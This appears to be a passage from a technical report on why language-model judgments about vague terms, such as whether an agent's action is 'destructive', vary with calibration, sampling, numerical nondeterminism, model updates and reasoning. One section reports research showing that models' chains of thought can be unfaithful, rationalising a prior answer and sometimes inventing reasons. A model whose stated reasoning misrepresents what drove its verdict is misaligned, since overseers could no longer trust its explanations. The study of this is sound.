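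Labelled data can also improve the bias corrections. Zhou and colleagues used it to choose how much of the batch offset to subtract, which raised average accuracy over thirteen tasks from 74.3 to 75.3 per cent but did not improve accuracy on the word-sense test. *Boosting In-Context Learning in LLMs Through the Lens of Classical Supervised Learning* (2025) argues for more flexible corrections, because changing only the offset cannot help a model that ranks the cases wrongly. But for a term like "destructive", someone would first have to decide how to label the borderline cases.

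The developer may not want a corrected answer. Her agent acts on its biased probabilities, so a corrected answer predicts the agent's behaviour only if the company builds the same correction into its software.

### Whether calibration still helps

Recent tests suggest that calibration helps instruction-tuned models much less than base models. *RBCorr* compared contextual and batch calibration on four sets of yes/no questions. For the base version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, the two methods raised accuracy by an average of 9 and 13 points respectively. For the instruction-tuned version, both gains were under 2 points. On questions about which properties things have, such as whether an iguana basks in the sun, neither method improved the tuned model's accuracy of 86.3 per cent. With four-option questions, contextual calibration lowered the base model's accuracy by 10 to 14 points.

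The same study proposes a correction that subtracts each answer's average log-probability, measured over about 100 questions in which each answer is correct equally often. The researchers tested whether a correction estimated with one prompt format, such as a bare question, still worked with another, such as a question with instructions and examples. Only 10 per cent of these transfers kept at least four fifths of the benefit, compared with 22 per cent of transfers between datasets. On average, corrections moved between prompt formats did not raise accuracy. Zheng and colleagues had found that PriDe's estimates carried over reasonably well between exam subjects, but they tested only lettered options and did not apply as strict a standard. A developer who rewords a question should therefore estimate the correction again.

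Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of stability in *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?* They had Qwen3-8B, an open model, classify text on numbered scales, then reversed which number stood for which label. For two of the five datasets, the model judged whether posts were hateful or offensive, which is a kind of coverage judgment. Contextual calibration raised the flip rate by 3.3 points and lowered accuracy by 2.9, although it is meant to remove the bias under each numbering and so bring the two sets of verdicts closer together. PriDe left both measures almost unchanged.

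Averaging over the two numberings lowered accuracy by 1.1 points. Because averaging merges the answers into a single verdict, Wang and colleagues could not calculate a comparable flip rate for it. Reversing the numbers changed between 8.5 and 19.5 per cent of verdicts in ten frontier models, so the problem is not limited to small models. The researchers did not try the corrections on the frontier models.

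Adding solved examples to a prompt can improve accuracy more than calibration does. In their study of underspecified prompts, Pecher and colleagues found that calibration lowered a tuned Llama model's accuracy on film reviews from 84.8 to 83.4 per cent, while two examples per label raised it to 95.1 per cent. When the question is whether a term covers a particular case, though, the examples would also help to define the term.

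### Hidden probabilities and reasoning models

All these methods are simplest to apply when the provider releases token probabilities. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) describes a commercial interface that returns only the twenty most probable tokens. That is often enough for a yes/no question, but if every form of "no" falls outside the twenty, the developer learns only that the probability of "no" is small.

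If the provider releases no probabilities, she can estimate them by asking the same question repeatedly and counting the answers, as Zheng and colleagues did with 100 samples per question from GPT-3.5 Turbo. Calibration increases the sampling error because the probabilities from the real and neutral prompts are both estimates. With 100 samples of each prompt, the corrected log-odds of −0.23 in the first example have a standard error of 0.30, so she could not tell whether the corrected verdict was yes or no. She would need nearly 700 samples of each to rule out a yes with 95 per cent confidence.

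Counting sampled answers works even less well when a model is almost certain. In *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026), which studies moral judgments, the probability of "acceptable" was below 0.1 in 59 per cent of examples. The researchers therefore measured changes in log-odds, which make shifts visible even when the probability hardly moves. A hundred samples may contain no "acceptable", which would leave the log-odds calculated from those counts undefined.

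In a reasoning model, correcting the probabilities of the final "yes" or "no" cannot undo a bias that shaped the earlier steps, which have usually settled the answer by then. Estimating the bias from a neutral input doesn't help much either, because the model may reason about why the case is missing. Step-by-step reasoning doesn't necessarily remove the bias itself. When Zheng and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 Turbo to think step by step, its accuracy still varied with the letter of the correct option. That variation fell from 5.5 to 4.5 points on one benchmark and stayed about the same on another.

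Averaging still works in both situations, because it needs only complete answers. The developer can average the verdicts over opposed questions and both option orders, as Huang and colleagues did with the moral stories. This cancels preferences for a word or a position and needs no neutral input. Averaging cannot cancel a bias that favours the same verdict in every version, such as one caused by the way she describes the file.

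## Repeated runs, inference nondeterminism and new model versions

A model can give different answers even when the prompt is identical. Suppose the developer asks on Monday and again on Friday whether overwriting the cached file is destructive, and the answer changes. The software may have drawn a different token at random, the computation may have produced slightly different numbers, or the provider may have replaced the model. She can often switch off the random draws, but the numerical differences are harder to remove, and a customer of a commercial provider cannot control whether or when it replaces the model.

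### Sampling and temperature

When the software draws "yes" or "no" at random, two runs of the same prompt disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), where p is the softmax probability of "yes". The value of p depends on the temperature T and the gap g between the two logits. The table gives the flip rate for three actions, using invented values of g.

| Is it destructive? | Gap g | T = 2 | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | T = 0.2 |
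|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting the customer database | 6 | 9% | 0.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Overwriting the cached file | 1 | 47% | 39% | 21% | 1% |
| Moving a file to the trash | 0.02 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Lowering the temperature makes the answer about the cached file nearly constant. The answer about the trash stays close to 50/50 until the temperature is close to the size of the gap, and even at T = 0.01 two runs would disagree 21 per cent of the time. Some providers do not offer the setting. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) tested Claude Fable 5.1 without setting a temperature because the model does not accept one.

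In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) measured how often a model's verdict changes when the same question is repeated. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, chose the better of two responses to each of 29 questions, 50 times per question at a temperature of 1. On average, 13.6 per cent of a model's verdicts on a question differed from its majority verdict, a share Yagubyan calls the flip rate. Two runs picked at random disagree more often than that. The task was grading, and the responses were deliberately well matched, so the figure does not apply to judgments about word meaning, though the pattern may.

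About half of the questions accounted for most of the instability. The minority share averaged 23.6 per cent on 15 questions and 2.9 per cent on the other 14. With a minority share of 23.6 per cent, two runs disagree about 36 per cent of the time, close to the figure for the cached file at T = 1.

Setting the temperature to zero cut the average minority share to 2.8 per cent for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9 per cent for GPT-4.1-mini. GPT-4.1-mini's verdicts still split evenly on one question. Yagubyan attributes the remaining variation to numerical differences on OpenAI's servers. But the experiment also shuffled the order of the two responses between runs, so a preference for the first response could have caused some of the variation.

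Yagubyan also calculated how many runs a majority vote needs to match the verdict of all 50 runs with 95 per cent probability. The average was 11, but for the less stable questions even 50 were not enough. Similarly, with the invented gaps at T = 1, a vote of 11 runs returns "yes" 95 per cent of the time for the cached file but only 51 per cent for the trash.

Repeated runs can also help identify judgments that are sensitive to wording. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) put nearly 3,000 moral dilemmas to four models and then altered the dilemmas in about 30,000 ways. Alterations tended to change a model's verdict on the same dilemmas where its verdict varied between repeats. The same should hold for coverage judgments, because when the gap is small, either a random draw or rewording can change the answer.

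### Why temperature zero does not guarantee the same answer

The AI company Thinking Machines Lab showed in September 2025 that language models often give different replies to an identical prompt even at a temperature of zero, where the replies should be the same. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, its researchers sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large open model, Qwen3-235B, 1,000 times at this setting and got 80 different replies. The 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens and first differed at Feynman's place of birth, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

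The differences start with rounding. A computer stores each number with a limited number of digits, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions, which means the addition is not associative. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. A language model adds long lists of numbers in every layer, so a different order can slightly change the final logits.

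The order changes because a server processes many users' requests together, in a batch. The programs that do the arithmetic, called kernels, divide up the sums differently depending on the size of the batch, which depends on how many other people are using the service. Thinking Machines Lab points out that the kernels a model uses to answer give identical results when the whole batch is identical, although many engineers had blamed the variation on the unpredictable order in which the parallel parts of a chip finish their work. The variation looks random to a user because she cannot see or control the other requests in her batch.

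The type and number of chips can also change a model's output. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four open models at temperature zero on two types of chip, with two or four chips and three batch sizes. In one case, two setups produced different replies to the same question because the order of the two most probable tokens was reversed. One setup gave "know" a probability of 49.75 per cent and "have" 43.91 per cent, a gap of about 0.12 logits. The other gave both words almost exactly 46.6 per cent, with "have" very slightly ahead. These runs used BF16, a common 16-bit number format that can represent only multiples of 0.125 between 16 and 32. The differences almost disappeared with 32-bit numbers, which take up twice as much memory.

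Prefix caching can have a similar effect. To save time, a server may store its calculations for the start of a prompt and reuse them when another prompt starts the same way, as every request to an agent with a long system prompt does. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) found that this reuse could change the output even when requests were sent one at a time, so that other users could not affect the batch.

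### Borderline answers change first

Suppose rounding shifts the gap between "yes" and "no" by 0.03 towards "no". For the trash, the gap goes from 0.02 to −0.01, and the answer at temperature zero changes from yes to no. For the cached file, the gap shrinks from 1.00 to 0.97, and for the database from 6.00 to 5.97, so both answers stay the same. In general, if rounding can move each logit by at most ε, it can reverse only gaps smaller than 2ε.

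Chu, Zhou and Zhang (2026) tested five open models in *MarginGate* and found that changing the batch size changed the chosen token at only 0.3 to 1.3 per cent of steps, counting each reply up to its first difference. Where the token changed, the runner-up was typically within 0.25 logits of the top candidate, while at other steps it usually was not. Most steps in a reply only finish a word or a fixed phrase, so the average rate probably understates the risk that a single "yes" or "no" will change on a borderline case.

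Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured how probabilities varied when they ran four open models 50 times per setup on four kinds of chip. The logits varied by about the same amount throughout, but the probabilities varied noticeably only when they were between roughly 0.1 and 0.9. This follows from the softmax, since a small change in the gap between two logits changes a probability p by about p(1 − p) times as much. A shift of 0.03 in the gap moves a probability of 0.50 by 0.75 percentage points and a probability of 0.998 by less than 0.01 points. At a temperature of 1, a shift of 0.75 points would be hard to distinguish from the variation caused by random sampling. Numerical differences therefore matter most to a developer who chooses temperature zero to get a fixed answer.

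Small differences can grow in long replies. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) compared replies generated alone with replies generated in changing batches. The replies often matched for hundreds of tokens but diverged quickly after the first token that differed. But replies with different wording can express the same judgment. "Queens, New York" and "New York City" are both correct, and 80 different explanations of why overwriting a file is destructive could all reach the same verdict. Counting distinct replies therefore overstates the instability of coverage judgments.

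### What repeatable computation costs

Thinking Machines Lab's remedy is batch-invariant computation, in which the kernels add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With it, all 1,000 replies about Feynman were identical. This is slower, because the kernels can no longer use the fastest way to divide up each sum. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the usual software, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds with an improved one.

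Later work has reduced this overhead. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, a widely used program for running models on servers, adopted the new kernels, and *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports an overhead of about 34 per cent for SGLang. The overhead can still be much higher on a shared server. Gond and colleagues found that when one of eleven simultaneous requests needed a repeatable answer, the slower kernels had to process all eleven, and output fell from 931 to 415 tokens per second.

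Their own system generates text in the usual way. For requests that need repeatable answers, it then recomputes the text in a fixed order and discards whatever does not match. Chu and colleagues recheck only the steps where the two most likely tokens are close in probability. These made up 15 to 19 per cent of steps for two ordinary models and about half for a small reasoning model. *CoRun* (2026) controls the size of the batches instead of replacing the kernels, and reports 15 to 324 per cent more output than batch-invariant computation.

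Developers who run an open model on their own servers can use any of these methods, but customers of a commercial provider benefit from them only if the provider uses them. The methods also provide no better basis for deciding close cases. A batch-invariant server would always give the same answer about moving a file to the trash, but with a gap of 0.02, that answer depends on how the kernels round, and a different chip or software version could consistently produce the opposite answer.

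### Perfect repetition with different wordings

A model that never varies between identical runs can still return "yes" for one wording of a question and "no" for another. A developer who repeated only one wording would wrongly conclude that the model's interpretation of the word was stable.

Riasat (2026), in *When Stability Fails*, observed this in a scientific task. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 selected genes from a fixed table of statistics, ten times for each prompt. Each model's selections barely changed when the same prompt was repeated. Two of the prompts asked for a ranked list of 20 genes in slightly different words. Riasat measured the overlap between the resulting lists as the number of genes in both divided by the number in at least one. The overlap was 1.00 for Claude, 0.74 for GPT-5.2 (17 shared genes) and 0.08 for Gemini (3 shared genes).

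Gemini's low score is not clear evidence of instability, because one prompt put more emphasis on statistical significance and the other on effect size. A careful analyst could have produced two different lists without contradicting herself. The experiment does show that ten identical runs are no test of whether a model's answers depend on wording in this way. Claude's perfect score also doesn't mean that it did the task well, since in another ranking test it listed 20 genes per run that were not in the table.

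A cleaner comparison in Yagubyan's grading experiment used two prompts that gave the same task in different words. Over 20 runs of each prompt, the majority verdict differed between the two prompts in 5 of 20 combinations of model and question. Some of those differences may be due to chance, because a majority vote of 20 runs is unreliable when a model's verdicts are evenly split.

### When the provider replaces the model

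In 2023, Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The versions differed greatly in how they handled mathematics, sensitive questions and code, and OpenAI had not disclosed when or how it updated them. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that they also measured how often a single version gave a different answer when a question was repeated, and found rates of 2.8 and 7.0 per cent. Those models are now out of date, but a comparison of versions still needs this kind of repeat baseline, or random variation will look like drift.

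Recent models can change just as sharply. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (Guo, 2026), twenty models released in 2026 reviewed papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. On 183 randomly chosen papers, the share rated worth accepting fell by 52 percentage points between Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, and Opus 5.5, released in September. It fell by 53 points between two versions of Gemini on 60 papers. Rerunning either version of Opus on a smaller sample changed the outcome for only one paper. However, five of eleven steps between successive generations moved the share by no more than 12 points.

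Deciding whether a paper deserves acceptance, like judging word meaning, requires a model to draw a line along a scale. Opus 4.6 and Opus 5.5 drew that line in very different places, although they ranked the papers in a fairly similar order, with a correlation of 0.73 on 57 of them. Even when Guo told both more explicitly to accept roughly the top 30 per cent, Opus 4.6 accepted 92 per cent and Opus 5.5 accepted 12 per cent.

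An update could move the boundary of "destructive" in the same way. If a new version lowered the log-odds of "yes" by 1.5 for every action, the probability of "yes" for the cached file would fall from 73 to 38 per cent, and the most likely answer would change. The order of the actions would stay the same, and so would the answer about the database, so a test of only clear cases would miss the update.

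The direction of a change is also hard to predict from earlier updates. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) tested models as essay graders and found that scoring agreement rose from Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5, then fell by more from 4.5 to 4.6.

### Changes behind an unchanged name

Many providers offer dated model versions that are supposed to stay the same. Facchini tested one, a GPT-4.1 version dated April 2025, in September 2025 and again a year later, using the same prompts and 5,400 calls each time. The prompts asked whether to invest in an invented start-up, and how much. Only the founder's name, gender and university varied between prompts. Taken together, the nine effects of the founder's profile had changed by more than chance would explain (p = 0.005). The advantage of an elite university shrank from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations, and was 0.38 five weeks later.

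This is moderate evidence of an unannounced change. None of the nine effects changed significantly on its own under the strictest test, and Facchini had no server record confirming which model answered in 2025. It is also unclear from the replies whether OpenAI altered the model or only the software around it. Huang likewise found, in his study of moral dilemmas, that yes/no judgments shifted while the model name stayed the same, and he could find no notice from the provider. For comparison, when Claude models received identical prompts two to four weeks apart, their answers matched 97.5 to 98.8 per cent of the time.

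Providers sometimes announce that a name now refers to a different model. For example, from 8 October 2026, Google sent requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Providers also withdraw models, and of the four that Facchini tested in September 2025, only GPT-4.1 was still available in the same way a year later. The notice that providers promise before such changes ranges from none to six months.

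Outsiders can detect some unannounced changes. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) compares the token probabilities that a service returns over time and can detect a single step of additional training. But only 23 per cent of the services it could reach through OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, returned probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) aims to detect changes cheaply without access to a model's internals. Either method can show the developer that something has changed, but not whether the agent still interprets "destructive" as it did before.

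### What an old reading is worth

If the developer recorded in September 2025 that her agent called overwriting a cached file destructive, the record still helps explain what the agent did at the time, but it is much weaker evidence about a successor. Broad tendencies may persist across versions. In Facchini's study, models from five providers favoured founders from elite universities in all sixteen rounds of testing. But the size and form of the advantage varied. The older DeepSeek model mainly gave those founders more money, while its successor mainly funded them more often.

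The old record is therefore a reasonable guide to the new model's answer about deleting a customer database, but she would have to test the cached file again after the update because the record predicts that answer poorly. A company that runs an open model on its own servers can avoid this problem by keeping the same model and software, and its old readings remain valid until it changes either one.

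## Whether reasoning before answering makes judgments more stable

A developer who gets different answers about the cached file could tell the model to reason before answering. On exam questions, writing out the steps in a chain of thought makes models' answers much more stable. Borderline cases are harder to stabilize because there are good arguments on both sides, and chance partly determines which ones the model writes down.

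### An average over possible chains

A reasoning model's probability of answering yes is an average over all the chains of reasoning it might write, such as these three invented ones for "Is overwriting the cached file destructive?"

| Main point of the chain | Share of runs | Probability of yes afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The old contents are gone | 45% | 98% |
| A script can rebuild the file in minutes | 40% | 3% |
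| Another program may be using the file | 15% | 90% |

Weighting the probability of a yes after each chain by how often the model produces that chain gives an average of 0.45 × 0.98 + 0.40 × 0.03 + 0.15 × 0.90 = 0.59. After any of these chains, the model gives its verdict a probability of at least 90 per cent, yet two runs would produce different verdicts 48 per cent of the time. The rate would be the same for a model that answered immediately with a 59 per cent chance of yes. Reasoning makes verdicts differ less often between runs only if it moves the average probability of a yes further from one half, and a confident reply is not evidence that it has done so.

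In this example, 86 per cent of the variance comes from differences between chains and only 14 per cent from the final choice of yes or no. Rewording the question can change the verdict by making some chains more common. If a new wording led to the second chain in 60 per cent of runs, the first in 30 per cent and the third in 10 per cent, the probability of yes would fall to 40 per cent, even though the model's confidence after each chain would be unchanged.

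### What reasoning can correct

Reasoning should reduce the instability that comes from questions that are hard to parse, such as "Do you disagree that John is not covered?" from the insurance experiment. A model that answers immediately has to interpret the policy, undo two negatives and choose a word all in one step. If it first writes that the policy covers John, it only has to work out which answer expresses that. Reasoning should also help a model apply a stated definition. If a specification defines an action as destructive only when nobody can recover the data, the model can check for a way to recover the file before it answers.

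Reasoning may also weaken a model's bias toward particular first words in its reply. *Wrong Prediction, Right Answer* suggests that a model is more likely to give every item the same label when it has to complete a whole deduction in a single token, though the paper calls the link to reasoning speculative. Huang has more direct evidence from moral dilemmas. When the answer labels were real words for yes and no, Claude Sonnet 4.5's preference between them fell from 0.38 to about zero once it reasoned.

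### Voting over several chains

Xuezhi Wang and colleagues at Google introduced self-consistency in 2022. The model answers the same question several times, writing a new chain of reasoning each time, and the most common final answer is taken as the result. They developed the method for problems with one correct answer, such as arithmetic, where sound chains tend to agree with each other more often than flawed ones do.

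As with any prompt, a majority vote over repeated runs does little to stabilise a close case. The model answers yes for the cached file in 59 per cent of runs, so a vote over 11 runs returns yes only 73 per cent of the time, and it takes about 100 runs to reach 96 per cent. A vote also can't correct an error that the model makes in most runs, which can happen when a specification redefines a familiar word.

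Voting can make sensitivity to wording look worse. In the example, the model answered yes 59 per cent of the time to one wording and 40 per cent of the time to the other, so single runs of each would disagree 52 per cent of the time. Taking the majority vote of 101 runs would make the answer to each wording very repeatable, but the two votes would disagree about 94 per cent of the time, because most answers are yes for one wording and no for the other.

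### Reasoning that follows the verdict

A model may already favour an answer before it starts writing the chain of thought that appears to produce it. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues tested this in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) with 4,834 pairs of comparison questions, such as "Is X south of Y?" and "Is Y south of X?" They filtered the pairs so that giving the same answer to both questions was a contradiction, then had fifteen models reason step by step and answer each question ten times.

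They flagged a pair if accuracy on its two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points and the errors matched the model's general preference for yes or no on that kind of question. This rule excludes most random variation. GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate, at 13.5 per cent of pairs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate was 1.84 per cent with an ordinary step-by-step prompt and 0.04 per cent with its extended thinking mode. These are older models. The rates count only systematic contradictions, so they understate how often answers changed.

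In one of their examples, Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It compared hemispheres and correctly said no. Asked the reverse, it said that "south of" isn't meaningful for places on different continents, and again said no. Over 200 runs of each question, it answered no 99 per cent of the time to the first and 63 per cent to the second. The model applied a different standard for the phrase in each reply, though each reply looks reasonable if read alone. A coding agent could do the same with "destructive", answering no when asked whether overwriting the file is destructive, because of the script, and no when asked whether it is non-destructive, because of the lost contents.

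Arcuschin and colleagues do not claim to have proved that the preference caused the argument. Changing the order of the names might instead lead a model to recall different facts and so reach a different answer. However, they found that a model's internal activations partly encoded the preference before any reasoning began. The problem also became slightly more common when they raised Claude's thinking budget from 1,024 to 64,000 tokens, in some cases because Claude invented reasons for an answer where it had previously declined to answer.

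Models may be especially prone to rationalising their answers in borderline cases. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found that reasoning mostly left the answer unchanged when a model already had a strong belief, and was more likely to be unfaithful when the belief was weak. Listing the possible answers can also encourage rationalisation. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) tested reasoning about other people's beliefs and found that reasoning models did better without listed answers, because they had been searching for superficial reasons to pick one.

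### Small words in the chain

Each word in a chain of reasoning affects the words that follow, so even an unimportant early word could change the argument. Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?*, removed one earlier word at a time and checked whether the model's most likely next word changed. In one case, deleting "and" changed that word from "complete" to "significant". They then asked the same model whether deleting the word would make a difference.

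Two Qwen models reported no influence for between 31 and 80 per cent of the words that had changed their next word, depending on the benchmark, and two Gemma models did so for between 11 and 46 per cent. Human annotators looked at 150 of the words one Qwen model had dismissed and agreed that 87 per cent were superfluous to the reasoning.

These figures don't measure how often a stray word reverses a coverage judgment, because a different next word often changes only the phrasing, and the benchmarks covered mathematics and factual questions. They do suggest that the developer can't ask the model which words in her question mattered and get a reliable answer. She would have to remove or replace the words and run the question again.

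### Three different kinds of improvement

Studies reporting that reasoning "helps" have measured quite different things. Suppose that 60 per cent of people would call the overwriting destructive, and that reasoning raises the model's probability of answering yes from 59 to 98 per cent. Its flip rate between runs falls from 48 to 4 per cent, and it matches the human majority far more reliably. But its probability was one point away from the share of people who say yes and is now 38 points away, and its answers give no sign that the case is close. If reasoning had instead lowered the probability to 2 per cent, the flip rate would have fallen just as much, but the model would almost always have contradicted the majority.

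Similarly, GPT-5's judgments about legal terms were fairly robust to rewording when it reasoned, but they did not track human opinion well.

### Fewer changed verdicts

No published experiment seems to switch reasoning on and off for ordinary coverage judgments, so the evidence on flip rates comes from related tasks. In Huang's moral dilemmas, reasoning made verdicts depend more sharply on a model's leaning. For an open Qwen model, reasoning reduced the width w in the formula given earlier from 0.27 to 0.145. With no response bias and a slight leaning of 0.2, this raises the chance of a yes from 68 to 80 per cent and lowers the flip rate between runs from 44 to 32 per cent.

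Reasoning also made that model's ratings more consistent across equivalent versions of a question. Their spread fell from 0.40 to 0.18 on a scale from −1 to 1. A second open model, Nemotron, did not become more consistent, and its bias on yes/no questions grew.

Reducing a model's bias may not make its judgment more stable on a case in the exact middle. When Claude Haiku 4.5 reasoned, the strength of its preference for "no" fell by 59 per cent, but the width of the range over which its answers were uncertain fell slightly more. For a dilemma on which the model had no leaning, reversing the question would still have moved the probability of endorsement between about 25 and 75 per cent without reasoning, and between 23 and 77 per cent with it. Reasoning did, however, greatly narrow the range of cases affected.

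A model's reasoning setting doesn't always determine how much it reasons. At the low-effort setting, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote no reasoning on 99 per cent of Huang's calls. With a budget of 8,000 tokens, Sonnet 4.6 used a median of seven. Switching reasoning off may not stop it either. *Thinking Inertia* (2026) found that models with the setting off still wrote out inferences in their visible replies, although least often for yes/no questions. Comparisons of settings are therefore hard to interpret unless researchers also report how much reasoning each model actually wrote.

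More reasoning can make an answer more sensitive to irrelevant framing. *On Emotion-Sensitive Decision Making of Small Language Model Agents* (2026) found that emotional manipulation changed Qwen3 models' choices more in thinking mode, and that longer reasoning chains were associated with more changed choices.

### "Some", "or" and the length of the chain

The test closest to word meaning comes from *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026). Someone who hears "Some boys play" usually concludes that not all of them do, although the sentence is strictly true even if every boy plays. Kou, Yang and colleagues asked models whether the speaker believes that not all boys play, and varied only how much each model reasoned.

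Reasoning made 30 of 40 open models interpret "some", "or" or both more literally. The share of "not all" readings of "some" fell by 28 percentage points for Qwen3-8B and by 51 for Qwen3-32B. In GPT-5 it fell by 21 points between minimal and high reasoning effort. But the share rose by 9 and 17 points in two versions of DeepSeek-V4. In Claude Sonnet 4.6 it rose by 21 points when the model had to answer yes or no, but fell by 5 when it had three answers to choose from.

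To see when the reading changed, Kou and colleagues cut chains of reasoning short and made the model answer. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) had used the same technique to test whether a verdict was already fixed. Qwen3-8B took "some" to mean "not all" 36 per cent of the time with no reasoning, 52 per cent after 128 tokens and 1 per cent after the full chain. In 67 per cent of chains, an early answer was "not all" and the final one was literal, so for these words the start of the chain usually did not fix the verdict.

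At 1 per cent, two complete runs on the same sentence can disagree only about 2 per cent of the time on average. The model's judgments are then very stable, but it has settled on a reading that most listeners would not choose. If a specification said "you may delete some of the log files", an agent that reasoned this way might take it as permission to delete them all. This is a guess, because the experiment did not test permissions.

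The length of the reasoning budget matters as much as whether the model reasons at all. Compared with no reasoning, Qwen3-8B's "not all" readings of "some" rose by 37 points when the researchers stopped it after 128 tokens and fell by 22 points when they stopped it after 1,024. A developer who tests an agent with a short budget and deploys it with a long one could get the opposite interpretation. Reasoning affected ordinary descriptive words differently, making larger Qwen3 models slightly more likely to take "adequate" to mean "not good". "Destructive" is more like "adequate" than "some", so it isn't safe to predict that reasoning would lead to a more literal reading in the cached file example.

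### Agreement with people who disagree

In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025), Ni, Fan and colleagues tested whether reasoning helps models predict disagreement among human annotators. The annotators had labelled posts as hateful or not, identified emotions in posts, and chosen the more helpful of two chatbot replies. Deciding whether a post counts as hateful is a kind of coverage judgment. The models received the annotators' guidelines and estimated the share of annotators who would choose a given label.

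The study compared DeepSeek-R1 models, trained to reason by rewards for verifiably correct answers, with ordinary instruction-tuned models, which were run with and without step-by-step reasoning. It tested these three conditions at five model sizes, with two ways of obtaining the predicted share, and with and without solved examples in the prompt, for a total of 60 set-ups. One set of items contained only disputed cases, where the minority made up between a third and a half of the annotators.

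On the disputed items, the R1 models beat their ordinary counterparts in only 18 per cent of 50 comparisons, but step-by-step reasoning improved the ordinary models' predictions in 70 per cent of comparisons. Forcing the R1 models to reason for longer made no significant difference.

Errors were large with and without reasoning. Averaged over the five data sets, with no solved examples in the prompt, predictions missed the true share by 26 points without reasoning, 21 with step-by-step reasoning and 25 for the R1 models. With solved examples, the figures were 24, 24 and 26. A constant guess of 50 per cent would have missed by at most 17 points, although the models did not know that every item was disputed.

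Ni and colleagues think the training is a more likely cause than the reasoning itself. In 85 per cent of the 40 cases they read closely, the R1 model's responses took it as given that all annotators would apply the guidelines in the same way, while the ordinary model's responses discussed how people from different backgrounds might react. Training that rewards a single correct answer could well encourage that assumption. But the two kinds of model differ in more than one way, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

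### Losing track of how close a case is

A model may answer "yes" whether it gives that answer a probability of 55 or 95 per cent. *TrustJudge* (2025) proves more generally that two different probability distributions can produce the same discrete score. When the model answers without reasoning, a developer can recover the difference from the token probabilities, if the provider releases them. But once the model has written a chain of thought, the probabilities of its answer mostly reflect that chain.

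Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, measured how reasoning affects the spread of verdicts from models that grade text. They had each model write one chain of reasoning per question, then recorded the probabilities of its possible verdicts. When GPT-4o chose between two responses, the standard deviation of its verdict, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.065 without reasoning and 0.002 with it. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama, it fell from 0.318 to 0.215. These figures measure the model's certainty after a single chain, and another chain might have led to an equally certain but opposite verdict.

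Running many reasoning chains doesn't necessarily restore the lost gradation. Kamath, Madathil and colleagues (2026), in *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences*, asked people and eight reasoning models how likely one event was given another, such as heavy traffic after an accident. Each model rated each of 210 items 30 times. The models' ratings agreed with people's for very likely and very unlikely events, but were rarely in the middle of the scale and almost never varied as much as people's. A new group of people reproduced the middle ratings.

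The study had no condition with reasoning switched off, so its results don't show that reasoning caused the missing middle. In a follow-up, Claude Opus 4.6 gave almost the same rating on every run without writing out any reasoning. In *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), where models predicted individual people's survey answers, reasoning instead widened the spread of Gemma 4's predictions from 83 to 93 per cent of the human spread. However, that spread is between different simulated people, not between runs of one question.

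For the cached file, the developer can still estimate how close her agent is to changing its answer by sampling many complete reasoning chains and counting their verdicts. The count would describe her agent under that wording and reasoning budget, but it would not measure what share of people would call the overwriting destructive.

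## Whether the instability mirrors the vagueness of human concepts

An agent that changes its answer about whether overwriting the cached file is destructive may be doing what people do with vague words. English speakers would probably disagree about this case, and some would change their minds if asked again a month later. If models' answers vary on the same cases for the same reason, part of the instability comes from the language, and better scoring or steadier computation will not remove that part.

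### People and borderline items

McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978), in *Natural categories*, gave 30 students 540 pairs such as "apple, fruit" and asked whether the first thing belonged to the second category. The students judged the full list twice, some weeks apart. They agreed that a chair is furniture and a cucumber is not, and they gave the same answers both times. They disagreed about items like bookends and often reversed their own earlier answers. *5.2 Nature of Categories*, a textbook chapter, reports that people reversed up to 22 per cent of their judgments on borderline items.

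People disagree with their own earlier answers less often than they disagree with each other. When a group divides evenly over an item, two members picked at random give different answers half the time. If each member changes her answer 22 per cent of the time when asked again, then by the law of total variance, 0.22 / 0.50, or 44 per cent, of the variation comes from people changing their minds and the rest from lasting differences between them.

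Hampton and Passanisi, in *When Intensions Do not Map Onto Extensions*, describe similar results from several other experiments. In one, people rated how typical items were of a category on two occasions. Each person's two sets of ratings correlated at about 0.8, while different people's ratings correlated at only 0.3 to 0.6. Some of the lasting differences between people are differences of principle. In a study of which activities count as sports, one group accepted darts, chess and billiards about 80 per cent of the time but hiking only 40 per cent, and a second group did the reverse.

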